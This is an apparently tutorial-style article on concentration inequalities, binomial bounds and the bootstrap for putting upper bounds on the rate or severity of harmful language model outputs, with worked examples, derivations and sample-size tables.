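# Concentration inequalities and the bootstrap for bounding the risk of language model outputs

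## Losses, risks and what an upper bound promises

Concentration inequalities and the bootstrap are statistical methods for judging how far an estimate from a sample may be from the true value for the whole population. A concentration inequality is a theorem that bounds the probability of a large gap between a sample average and its expected value. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and uses the variation among them to estimate the size of the gap. Evaluators of language models use both methods to turn a few hundred or a few thousand scored outputs into an upper bound on the harm in all future outputs.

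Suppose an evaluator finds 5 harmful responses among 500, or 1%. A decision to deploy depends on the harmful share among future responses, which could well be 1.5% or 2%. Concentration inequalities give an upper bound on that share with a guarantee that holds at every sample size, but the bound is often loose. The bootstrap usually gives a lower bound than this, but its guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. An important practical question is how much the two bounds differ at the sample sizes evaluators can collect.

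### From one prompt to one score

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, describe an organisation that wants to deploy a chatbot but worries about toxic replies. To test this case, they use 3,500 user queries from a public Anthropic data set. The language model Flan-T5-XXL responds to each query, and a separate classifier, Detoxify, gives each response a toxicity score. The statistical analysis requires only these scores, so the method works equally well for a model that the evaluator can access only through a company's interface.

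Zollo and colleagues use *loss* for the score of a single output and *risk* for a summary of the loss over the whole population of outputs. Losses run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse, so a score where higher is better is subtracted from 1. Many safety evaluations use a cruder pass/fail loss, which is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also uses this loss. The mean of a pass/fail loss is the probability of a harmful output.

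The evaluator also has to say which population the risk describes. Nazeri and colleagues fix one prompt and ask how often the model answers it harmfully. The only randomness comes from the model, which picks each token (roughly, a word) by chance and so can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, also draw the prompt at random and include the variation among human raters. A model can have a low risk over random prompts but a very high risk on a particular rare prompt. For the same reason, as Zollo and colleagues warn, a bound on a population's risk does not guarantee that the risk is low for each individual in it.

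### Three summaries of twenty losses

Here are twenty invented losses in increasing order. Treat them for the moment as the entire population:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.90

The 20 losses add up to 2.00, so the *mean loss* (also called the expected loss) is 0.10. The mean describes the total harm fairly well, but it doesn't show that one output has a loss of 0.90.

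Two measures from finance describe the worst losses in the list. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define *value at risk* (VaR) at level β as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability β. At β = 0.90, the VaR is 0.30, the smallest number that at least 18 of the 20 losses do not exceed. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level β is the average of the worst 1−β share of losses. The worst tenth of the list is two outputs, with losses of 0.30 and 0.90, so the CVaR at level 0.90 is 0.60.

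Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain the difference in *Expected Shortfall*. VaR is the minimum loss among the worst cases, and CVaR, which they prefer to call expected shortfall, is the average loss among them. VaR therefore does not depend on how large the losses beyond the threshold are. The last column of the table shows what happens if the worst loss is 0.40 instead of 0.90.

| Risk | Value on the list | Value with a worst loss of 0.40 |
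|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| VaR at level 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CVaR at level 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

CVaR is the average of the losses at or above VaR when the loss is continuous, but this common description can fail when losses tie at VaR. On this list, three losses are at or above 0.30, and their average of 0.50 is the mean of the worst 15%, not the CVaR. Averaging only the losses strictly above 0.30 gives 0.90, the mean of the worst 5%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, trace a good deal of confusion in the finance literature to this point. Their remedy is to average exactly the worst share 1−β, which on a finite list means sorting the losses and averaging that share of them, starting from the largest. Ties are very common in language model scores, especially pass/fail scores, so the remedy matters here too.

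All three risks can be computed from the quantile function Q, where Q(u) is the smallest value such that at least a fraction u of outputs have losses at or below it. The mean averages Q(u) over all levels u from 0 to 1. VaR is the single value Q(β), and CVaR averages Q(u) over the levels from β to 1. CVaR is therefore at least as large as VaR at the same level, so any upper bound on CVaR is also an upper bound on VaR, though it may be loose.

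### The sample is random and the risk is fixed

In practice nobody sees the population. The evaluator has a sample of n losses and computes from it a number U, the upper bound. Write R for the true risk. U is an upper bound at confidence 1−δ if

P(R ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability refers to the draw of the sample. R is one fixed number, which the evaluator does not know. U changes from sample to sample.

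Suppose a model's true rate of harmful outputs is 1.5%, and 1,000 evaluators each draw their own 500 outputs and compute an upper bound U with the same formula. Their values of U vary, and some fall below 1.5% because those samples happened to contain few harmful outputs. The formula's *coverage* is the share of such repeated samples in which U is at or above the true risk. At δ = 0.05, coverage should be at least 95%, so on average at most 50 of the 1,000 evaluators should report a bound that is too low.

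Once U has been computed, the true risk R either lies below it or does not, so a report of "at most 2%, with 95% confidence" does not mean that R is below 2% with a probability of 95%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) explain this in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. They quote Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, on whether the probability carries over to the finished interval: "The answer is obviously in the negative." A probability for R itself would require a prior distribution over possible risks, which is the Bayesian approach. The misreading is very common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found errors of this kind even among people with substantial statistical training.

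This distinction matters for deployment decisions. Suppose a company *certifies* a model for release whenever U is at or below a target α. If the true risk R is above α, the company can certify the model only when U is below R, which happens in at most a share δ of samples. With δ = 0.05, the rule therefore certifies any given unsafe model at most 5% of the time, but more than 5% of the certified models may be unsafe. For example, if a company tests 100 models that all have a risk above α, it will certify at most five on average, and every model it certifies will be unsafe.

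*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this guarantee from a weaker one. Some methods use the sample to choose a system and then guarantee that the chosen system's risk is at most α on average over samples. If half of all samples lead to a system with a risk of 0 and the other half to one with a risk of 4%, the average risk is 2%. This meets a target of 2%, but half of the deployments have twice the target risk.

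### At every sample size, or only in the limit

A bound is *finite-sample valid* if its coverage is at least 1−δ at every sample size and for every loss distribution that the assumptions allow. It is *asymptotically valid* if its coverage approaches 1−δ as n grows. An asymptotically valid bound may have 80% coverage at n = 100 without contradicting its theorem, which concerns only the limit. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) uses concentration bounds for this reason, after a section of results that are correct only in the limit.

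Chen and colleagues refer to finite-sample control in their introduction, but the theorem behind their main method holds only as n goes to infinity. It also assumes a continuous loss distribution, which a pass/fail score does not have. They describe alternatives that bound the entire quantile function at once and hold at a finite n, but they label these conservative. This trade-off between tightness and a finite-sample guarantee is typical of the field. The theory does not establish whether an asymptotic bound is good enough at 200 or 500 outputs, so this has to be measured.

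### A bound that never fails

If losses lie between 0 and 1, so do their mean, VaR and CVaR. The number 1 is therefore an upper bound on each of these risks for any model, with 100% coverage. This bound is useless because it also holds for a model that produces only abuse.

An upper bound can have exact coverage and still be uninformative. For example, one could roll a twenty-sided die and report a bound of 0 if it shows a one and a bound of 1 otherwise. For any true risk above 0, this procedure has exactly 95% coverage, even though it doesn't use the model's outputs. Morey and colleagues use a similar construction, an interval that is sometimes the whole number line and sometimes empty. Nazeri and colleagues encounter a similar problem in practice when they seek a lower bound on the probability of harm. When a sample contains no harmful output, the standard method returns a lower bound of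 zero, which is correct but uninformative.

The second criterion is *tightness*, how close the bound is to the true risk. If the target is 3% and the true risk is 1%, a method that typically returns 6% and one that typically returns 2% may both be valid, but only the second is likely to let the evaluator certify the model. With the first, the evaluator has to collect more samples or hold back a model that meets the target. Loose bounds often have excess coverage. A bound meant to hold in 95% of samples that actually holds in 99.9% could have been lower. A comparison of methods has to report both coverage and tightness, because a method can easily return a small number if it doesn't have to be valid.

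### What the methods assume

In their basic form, the bounds assume that the evaluation sample is drawn independently from the same population as in deployment. Independence means that, once the population is known, the loss of one output carries no information about the loss of another. Sampling from the same population requires the prompts to come from the same source and the model to run in the same way as in deployment. Zollo and colleagues require, for instance, that the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, be the same in both. The stated confidence no longer follows if the sample contains near-duplicate prompts, which violate independence, or if the users change, which makes the deployment population different from the one sampled.

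Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type concentration inequalities assume that the loss has a known range. *DARC* (2026), for example, states a Bernstein-type bound for independent draws from an interval [a, b], whose formula includes the width b − a. The range matters because a sample can easily miss a rare, enormous loss. If one output in a million has a loss of ten billion, such outputs contribute 10,000 to the mean, but a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain none of them. If the loss cannot exceed 1, those outputs contribute at most one millionth. This maximum has to come from the design of the score, because the largest loss in the sample may be far below the largest possible loss. Toxicity scores and pass/fail judgements already have a known maximum.

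### Two samples for comparing the methods

We compare the methods on two invented data sets, each with 500 independent outputs and a pass/fail loss. **Sample A** has 5 harmful outputs and **sample B** has none. All bounds are one-sided with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), so the whole 5% error probability is allotted to reporting too low a risk. A two-sided 95% interval usually allots 2.5% to each end, so its upper limit is higher.

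Sample A has a mean loss of 0.01. Its VaR at level 0.95 is 0, because 99% of the outputs are harmless. Its CVaR at the same level is 0.20, because the worst 25 outputs include all 5 harmful ones. These figures describe only the sample. If the true rate of harm were 1.5%, a sample of 500 would contain 5 or fewer harmful outputs about 24% of the time.

In sample B the mean, the VaR, the CVaR and the variance are all 0, which is a problem for any method that estimates uncertainty from the spread of the data. Evaluators of well-behaved models often get samples like this. An all-zero sample does not establish that the risk is zero, as *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) points out for attacks that try to extract training data from a model. A model that produces a harmful output with probability 1 in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of producing none in 500 independent trials.

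## Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds on the expected loss

The upper bounds in this section add a margin for sampling error to the sample mean m, which is 0.01 in sample A and 0 in sample B. They are valid at every sample size for independent losses between 0 and 1. The simplest, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, sets the margin using only the sample size and the range of the loss. For a model that rarely fails, bounds that also use the mean or the variance of the loss are much tighter.

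### Hoeffding's inequality in four steps

An upper bound on the true mean R is too low when the sample mean m falls too far below R. The derivation therefore limits the probability that R − m is at least some margin ε. Let D = R − X be the shortfall of a single loss X. D has mean zero and lies in an interval of width 1 because X does. R − m is at least ε exactly when the n shortfalls in the sample sum to at least nε.

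1. Exponentiate the error. For any positive number η, the shortfalls add up to at least nε exactly when exp(η × their sum) is at least exp(ηnε). The event is the same, but the exponential turns a sum into a product, which is easier to handle.

2. Apply Markov's inequality, which holds that a nonnegative quantity with average μ can reach a value a with probability at most μ/a. (If the average income is 50,000, at most a tenth of people can earn 500,000 or more.) Here it gives P(R − m ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ηnε) × E[exp(η × sum)]. Since the losses are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n equal factors E[exp(ηD)].

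3. Bound each factor from the range alone. Hoeffding's lemma states that E[exp(ηD)] ≤ exp(η²/8) for any D with mean zero and a range of width 1. To see why, take the logarithm of the factor as a function of η. It starts at 0 with slope 0, and its second derivative is the variance of D under a reweighted distribution on the same interval. No variable on an interval of width 1 has a variance above 1/4, so the logarithm never rises above η²/8.

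4. Optimise. The probability is now at most exp(n(η²/8 − ηε)) for every positive η. The exponent is smallest at η = 4ε, where the limit becomes exp(−2nε²).

Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the upper bound

U = m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 500 outputs and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.055, so the bound is 0.065 for sample A and 0.055 for sample B.

Taking the exponential of the error in the first step of Hoeffding's proof matters most at high confidence. Squaring the error instead gives Chebyshev's inequality. With 500 outputs, Chebyshev's margin is 0.10 at 95% confidence and 0.71 at 99.9%, while Hoeffding's margins are 0.055 and 0.083.

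Solving for n gives the sample size for a margin ε:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 600 outputs and a margin of 1 point requires 14,979. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% at the same margin requires only 54% more outputs.

Bentkus (2004) writes in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved on these inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added missing factors to two of them. The large gains for rare failures come instead from the variance in step 3.

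### The variance of a fair coin

Step 3 uses 1/4 as the variance of the loss. The loss has that variance only if it is pass/fail with a failure rate of 50%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a loss variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, so its standard deviation is about five times smaller. The error of a sample mean is proportional to the standard deviation, so Hoeffding's margin for this model is about five times wider than a large sample requires.

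The Hoeffding margin doesn't narrow when a sample contains fewer failures. At 500 outputs, it is 0.055 whether the sample contains no failures or 250. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) also criticizes Hoeffding intervals for staying very wide even when the variance is very low. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents the simple Hoeffding bound only as an illustration and recommends tighter bounds in practice.

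### The Chernoff form with relative entropy

Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper inequality, often called the Chernoff or Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. Its derivation differs only in step 3. The curve exp(−ηx) is convex, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Averaging over the losses gives

E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ 1 − R + R exp(−η).

The right-hand side is the exact value for a pass/fail loss with failure rate R, so pass/fail losses are the worst case for this argument among all losses with mean R. They also have the largest variance, R(1 − R), because X² ≤ X for any loss X between 0 and 1. This maximum is only 0.0099 at R = 0.01. The sharper derivation uses this fact, whereas Hoeffding's lemma uses 1/4 for every R.

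Optimising over η as before, the probability of a sample mean of t or lower, for any t below R, is at most exp(−n × kl(t, R)), where

kl(t, R) = t ln(t/R) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − R)).

The quantity kl is the *relative entropy* between two coins with failure rates t and R. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart.

No simple formula gives the upper bound itself, so a computer searches for it. As Bates and colleagues explain, the bound U is the largest risk R for which exp(−n × kl(m, R)) is still at least δ. If the true risk lies above U, then the sample mean was so low that the theorem gives it a probability below δ, and such samples occur at most a share δ of the time. For sample A the search looks like this:

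| Candidate risk R | Limit on the probability of 5 or fewer failures in 500 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 1.0% |

The limit falls to 5% just above R = 0.025, so U is about 0.025, compared with 0.065 from Hoeffding. In sample B, the relative entropy kl(0, R) equals −ln(1 − R), so the limit becomes (1 − R)^500, which is the exact probability of seeing no failures. It falls to 5% at R = 0.006.

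When a sample contains failures, the limit still has some slack. At R = 1.5%, the limit on the probability of 5 or fewer failures in sample A is 62%, while the true probability is about 24%. The exact binomial bounds in the next section remove this slack for pass/fail losses.

The Chernoff bound is never above Hoeffding's. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(t, R) ≥ 2(R − t)². To prove it for R ≥ t, subtract the right side from the left. The difference is 0 at R = t, and its derivative with respect to R is

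(R − t) × (1/(R(1 − R)) − 4).

Since R(1 − R) is at most 1/4, this derivative is never negative, so the difference can't fall below 0. The limit exp(−n × kl(m, R)) is therefore at most Hoeffding's exp(−2n(R − m)²) for every candidate risk R, so the search stops at or before Hoeffding's bound.

The gain from using Chernoff instead of Hoeffding is large when R is small, because 1/(R(1 − R)) is then much larger than 4. Near R = 1/2, the derivative is close to zero and the two bounds nearly coincide. For example, with 200 failures in 500 outputs, Hoeffding gives 0.4547 and Chernoff gives 0.4543. Hoeffding's formula is easier to compute by hand and to invert for a sample size, but there is no statistical reason to prefer it.

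Practical work often uses the smaller of the Chernoff bound and a bound from Bentkus's binomial inequality at each candidate risk. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025) uses this combination to choose a threshold for flagging wrong words in image captions.

### Bernstein's inequality, if the variance is known

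The Chernoff bound uses the largest variance that a loss with mean R can have. Graded scores, such as toxicity from 0 to 1, often have much lower variance. If most responses score close to 0.10 and none score near 1, the variance is far below the 0.09 of a pass/fail loss with the same mean, and a bound that uses the actual variance can be tighter.

Bernstein's inequality again changes step 3. The shortfall D never exceeds 1, and for such a variable

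exp(ηD) ≤ 1 + ηD + D²(exp(η) − 1 − η).

The middle term vanishes on average because D has mean zero, and the average of D² is the variance σ². Each factor is therefore at most exp(σ²(exp(η) − 1 − η)). For small η this is close to exp(σ²η²/2), which equals Hoeffding's exp(η²/8) when σ² = 1/4 and is smaller for any lower variance. After optimising over η and simplifying, the upper bound is

U = m + √(2σ² ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n).

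Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the bound in this form and credit it to George Bennett, whose slightly sharper inequality implies it. They note that for large n the bound's margin is close to 2σ times Hoeffding's. The square-root term is proportional to the standard deviation and shrinks like 1/√n. The other term shrinks like 1/n and does not depend on the variance. It covers the possibility that large losses are so rare that few or none appear in the sample.

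The variance therefore largely determines how many outputs an evaluation needs. Once n is large enough for the square-root term to dominate, the required sample size is about 2σ² ln(1/δ)/ε², so a loss with a quarter of the variance needs a quarter of the outputs. *DARC* reaches the same conclusion for human ratings of model responses, where a response that raters disagree on needs many more ratings than one they agree on. But its bound contains an unspecified constant, which *DARC* replaces in practice with a coefficient tuned on held-out data. Such a formula is useful for ranking responses, but it can't certify a risk, because that requires a known constant.

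If the true variance behind sample A were 0.0099, Bernstein's bound would be 0.01 + 0.011 + 0.002 = 0.023, slightly below the Chernoff bound. An evaluator could never use this result, because the variance of a pass/fail loss is R(1 − R), and knowing that a rarely failing model has a variance of 0.0099 means already knowing that its risk is 1%. For graded losses, the mean and variance are usually both unknown.

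### The price of estimating the variance

Replacing σ² with the sample variance s² does not give a valid bound, as Sample B shows. Its sample variance is 0, so the square-root term disappears and the formula gives ln(20)/1,500, or 0.2%. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% produces no failures in 500 outputs about 22% of the time. The bound would be too low in all of those samples, so it would fail far more often than the permitted 5%.

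Maurer and Pontil solve this problem by bounding the standard deviation as well. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

σ ≤ s + √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1)).

They then divide the error probability evenly, allowing δ/2 for this statement and δ/2 for Bernstein's inequality. At least one of the two fails with probability at most δ. This argument is called a union bound, and it replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(2/δ) throughout. Inserting the bound on σ into Bernstein's inequality gives

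R ≤ m + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) × (s + √(2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1))) + ln(2/δ) / (3n).

Multiplying out the brackets produces a term with s and an extra term of at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). The last term is at most a third of ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Since 2 + 1/3 = 7/3, the result is the *empirical Bernstein* bound:

U = m + √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Six sevenths of the additive term comes from uncertainty about the variance, and the rest comes from Bernstein's inequality. In sample B, for example, s is 0 but the bound on σ is 0.12, the standard deviation of the loss for a model that fails 1.5% of the time.

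For sample A, the bound is 0.039, the sum of the sample mean (0.010), the variance term (0.012) and the additive term (0.017). The additive term is the largest of the three, and for sample B it is the whole bound.

| Upper bound, 95% confidence | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| Chernoff | 0.025 | 0.006 |

A published interval may use a different constant. The two-sided interval in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* has ln(4/δ) where the one-sided bound has ln(2/δ), because it also splits the error probability between its two ends. The two-sided upper limit for sample A would be 0.044.

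Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, measured how much wider a bound's margin becomes when the variance has to be estimated. They simulated losses spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divided the margin of each empirical bound by the margin of Bernstein's inequality with the true variance. A ratio of 1 would mean that estimating the variance does not widen the margin.

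| Sample size | Maurer and Pontil | Uneven division of δ | Waudby-Smith and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.12 | 2.26 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The Maurer–Pontil ratio never reaches 1 because ln(2/δ) remains in the square root. Even when n is large enough to make the additive term negligible, the margin is 11% too large at δ = 0.05. Wang and Ramdas remove this excess by assigning a failure probability of only δ/n to the bound on the standard deviation and the rest of δ to Bernstein's inequality. The change helps at 10,000 outputs but slightly hurts at 1,000, so it has little value for most language model evaluations.

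The last column comes from a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that doesn't need a separate bound on the variance. It compares each loss with the average of the losses before it. The squared differences replace σ² in the exponential, so the whole error probability δ can be used for the mean. *Empirical Bernstein in smooth Banach spaces* (2024) describes it as the only closed-form interval known to its authors whose leading term matches that of Bernstein's inequality, including the constant. On sample B, the version that Wang and Ramdas analyse gives just under 0.01, better than Maurer and Pontil's 0.017 but above Chernoff's 0.006.

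These simulated uniform losses have a variance of 1/12, about eight times that of sample A. When failures are rarer, the square-root term is smaller and the additive term makes up more of the margin. At a true variance of 0.0099 and 500 outputs, Bernstein's margin is 0.013 and Maurer and Pontil's is 0.029, a ratio of 2.3. For the uniform losses, the ratio had fallen to 1.44 by 1,000 outputs.

### How many outputs a clean sample needs

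Suppose an evaluator expects to see no failures and wants to certify a risk target α with 95% confidence. Setting each bound equal to α and solving for n gives the smallest sufficient sample size.

| Target α | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 174 | 59 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 862 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,497,867 | 8,609 | 2,995 |

Hoeffding's bound requires a sample size proportional to 1/α², where α is the target risk. The additive term of empirical Bernstein and the Chernoff bound for a clean sample both give a sample size roughly proportional to 1/α. Making the target ten times stricter therefore takes a hundred times as many outputs with Hoeffding and about ten times as many with the other two. At a target of 0.1%, whether the evaluation is feasible depends on which bound is used.

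All three sample sizes rise considerably when a few outputs fail. If the observed failure rate is 0.5%, half of a 1% target, Hoeffding's bound requires about 59,900 outputs, empirical Bernstein about 4,200 and Chernoff about 1,900. An evaluator who plans for 299 outputs with no failures and then finds one can't certify the target with that sample.

### Graded losses can reverse the order

The empirical Bernstein bound is looser than the Chernoff bound on both samples because the losses are pass/fail. The mean of a pass/fail loss determines its variance, so the Chernoff bound uses the correct variance for each candidate risk. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound estimates the variance separately and adds a margin for error in that estimate.

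The comparison changes when the scores are graded and cluster around their mean. Two more invented samples illustrate this, each with 500 losses and a mean of 0.10. The first consists of 50 failures and 450 passes, and the second of toxicity scores with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Upper bound, 95% confidence | Pass/fail losses | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Chernoff | 0.136 | 0.136 |
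| Empirical Bernstein | 0.154 | 0.123 |

The Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds use only the sample's mean and size, so they are the same for samples that differ only in variance. Bates and colleagues point to the extreme case of a loss with no variance, where the sample mean equals the risk and no margin is needed.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested open-weight models on eight data sets and compared the sample variance of their scores with m(1 − m), the largest variance that a mean of m permits. The median ratio was 1.00 for question answering and classification, where answers are either right or wrong. It was 0.80 for finding names in text, which has a graded loss, and 0.27 for extracting data into a structured format, where using the variance can therefore tighten the bound most.

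### When empirical Bernstein beats Hoeffding

Many evaluations report only Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein, because both have a closed formula. Kotte works out exactly when each is lower. The paper puts ln(2/δ) in both bounds, although the one-sided Hoeffding bound needs only ln(1/δ). It also divides by n, not n − 1, in the sample variance. Write L for ln(2/δ). Empirical Bernstein is at or below Hoeffding when

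√(2s²L / n) ≤ √(L / (2n)) − 7L / (3(n − 1)).

If the right-hand side is negative, no variance is small enough and Hoeffding is always tighter. At δ = 0.1 this happens for every sample of 34 or fewer outputs. From 35 outputs on, squaring both sides gives a condition on the variance:

s² ≤ c(n, δ) = (n / (2L)) × (√(L / (2n)) − 7L / (3(n − 1)))².

As n grows, c slowly approaches 1/4, the variance of the fair coin. At δ = 0.1, Kotte finds a threshold of 0.056 for 120 outputs and 0.147 for 600. Seven of the eight data sets have an average loss variance between 0.156 and 0.242, so Hoeffding would be the tighter bound on 600 outputs with such a variance. The exception is the data-extraction set, which has a variance of 0.007.

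Kotte's thresholds depend on using ln(2/δ) in both formulas. The rest of this section uses ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's bound, which makes that bound slightly tighter. The smallest sample for which empirical Bernstein can be tighter than Hoeffding then rises from 35 to 45 at δ = 0.1, and is 52 at δ = 0.05. The limit of the variance threshold for large samples falls from 0.25 to 0.203 at δ = 0.05. At that confidence level, empirical Bernstein is never tighter on a pass/fail loss with an observed failure rate between about 28% and 72%, however large the sample. With 500 outputs, it is tighter when there are at most 53 failures.

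Comparing widths isn't enough by itself to determine which bound will certify more models at a target α, because certification also depends on the sample mean m. Hoeffding certifies a model only if m is at most α − w, where w = √(L/(2n)) is its margin. A low mean forces a low variance, since s² can't exceed m(1 − m). So at a strict target, any sample that passes Hoeffding's test has a small variance and is likely to pass the empirical Bernstein test too.

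To find where this stops being true, Kotte takes the worst case, a pass/fail loss with a mean of exactly α − w. Hoeffding just certifies this sample. Empirical Bernstein fails to certify it if the variance (α − w)(1 − α + w) exceeds c(n, δ). Solving this quadratic for α gives what Kotte calls the *reversal frontier*:

α* = w + ½(1 − √(1 − 4c)).

At a target below α*, empirical Bernstein certifies every sample that Hoeffding certifies. Above α*, Hoeffding certifies some samples that empirical Bernstein doesn't. At δ = 0.1, α* is lowest at 88 outputs, where it is 0.169, and rises to 0.20 at 300, 0.23 at 600 and 0.32 at 5,000. Samples of 34 or fewer are no exception at low targets, because Hoeffding's margin then exceeds 0.20 and it can't certify those targets either. With the one-sided Hoeffding bound at δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 0.14 by the same algebra. For a harm target of a few percent,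 Hoeffding therefore never certifies a model that empirical Bernstein would reject.

Kotte's results match the algebra. The tested system withholds answers with low confidence scores, and each bound applies only to the released answers. Across 28,761 possible sets of released answers and seven targets, no reversal occurred below the frontier in sets of at least 35 answers. The variance condition held for 99.6% of the sets that Hoeffding certified, but for only 40.7% of all sets. At targets of 20% or lower, empirical Bernstein certified every configuration that Hoeffding did.

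One of the reversals involves Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on TriviaQA. Of its 222 released answers, 21.6% were wrong, and the target was 30% at δ = 0.1. The Hoeffding bound is 0.298, which certifies the model, while the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.316, which does not. The Chernoff bound is about 0.279. Kotte proves that the Chernoff bound certifies whatever Hoeffding's does, regardless of the variance, and attributes the reversal to the additive term in Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound.

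## Binomial and betting bounds, and the limit on any valid bound

With pass/fail losses, the number of failures among n independent outputs has a binomial distribution, which depends only on n and the failure rate R. The Chernoff bound limits the probability of seeing few failures, while the Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact probability, which a computer can find by adding up binomial probabilities. For sample A, Clopper–Pearson gives 0.021 and Chernoff gives 0.025. For sample B, both give 0.006, and no valid bound can be lower. For graded losses there is no exact distribution, and the tightest bounds come from an argument about gambling.

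### Inverting a binomial test

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published their interval in 1934. The search over candidate failure rates R works as for the Chernoff bound, but with the exact probability of k or fewer failures, where k is the number observed. The test rejects every rate at which this probability is below δ. The upper bound U is the largest rate that survives, so it solves

P(Bin(n, U) ≤ k) = δ,

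where Bin(n, U) is the number of failures in n outputs with failure rate U. For sample A, with 5 failures in 500, the exact probabilities are about a third or a quarter of the Chernoff limits:

| Candidate risk R | Chernoff limit | Exact probability of 5 or fewer failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 6.5% |
| 2.5% | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 3% | 1.0% | 0.25% |

The exact probability reaches 5% at a rate of about 0.021.

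To see why the bound is valid, suppose the true rate is 1.5%. The bound falls below 1.5% only if the test rejects 1.5%, which in a sample of 500 happens with 0, 1 or 2 failures. The probability of 2 or fewer failures is 2.0%, so the coverage is 98.0%. Rejecting at 3 failures as well would raise the probability of rejection to 5.8%, above the permitted 5%. Because failures come in whole numbers, coverage is usually somewhat above 1−δ, by an amount that depends on the true rate.

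Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, whose 95% upper limits are 0.023 for sample A and 0.0074 for sample B.

When a sample has no failures, the equation becomes (1 − U)^n = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With no failures in n outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is roughly 3/n. Certifying a risk of at most 1% therefore takes 299 failure-free outputs, the same number as with the Chernoff bound. The required sample rises to 473 outputs with one failure, 628 with two and 1,049 with five.

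These sample sizes apply when the evaluator fixes n in advance. Suppose an evaluator tests 299 outputs, finds one failure, and then tests another 174 to try to pass the 473-output test. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes at the first attempt 5.0% of the time and at the second another 2.6%. The overall error probability is therefore 7.6%, even though each test on its own has an error probability below 5%.

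### Why no valid bound can be lower on sample B

When all n losses are zero, no valid method can give an upper bound below 1 − δ^(1/n), even if it handles graded losses. Suppose a rule computes an upper bound from n losses, is valid for all loss distributions on [0, 1], and gives a bound u below 1 − δ^(1/n) when all n losses are zero.

1. Choose a failure rate p between u and 1 − δ^(1/n), and consider a pass/fail loss with that rate.
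2. The probability that all n losses are zero is (1 − p)^n. Since p is below 1 − δ^(1/n), this probability is greater than δ.
3. In every such sample the rule reports u, which is below the true risk p.

The rule therefore fails with probability greater than δ, which contradicts its validity. For sample B the limit is 0.00597. The Chernoff and Clopper–Pearson bounds both attain it, so no valid bound can improve on either for a clean sample.

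A similar argument shows that no valid bound can be lower than Clopper–Pearson for any number of failures, provided that more failures never lower the bound. If such a bound were lower than Clopper–Pearson at k failures, the true rate could lie between the two. The bound would then fall below the true rate whenever k or fewer failures occurred, which has probability above δ at that rate.

Both arguments assume that the bound depends only on the data. A rule that also uses randomness can sometimes give a lower bound, as the rule with the twenty-sided die did, but it must give a higher one at other times.

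The limit is a quick check on proposed methods. For example, the bootstrap can't be valid at every sample size. Sample B contains only zeros, so every resample does too, and the bootstrap gives a bound of 0.

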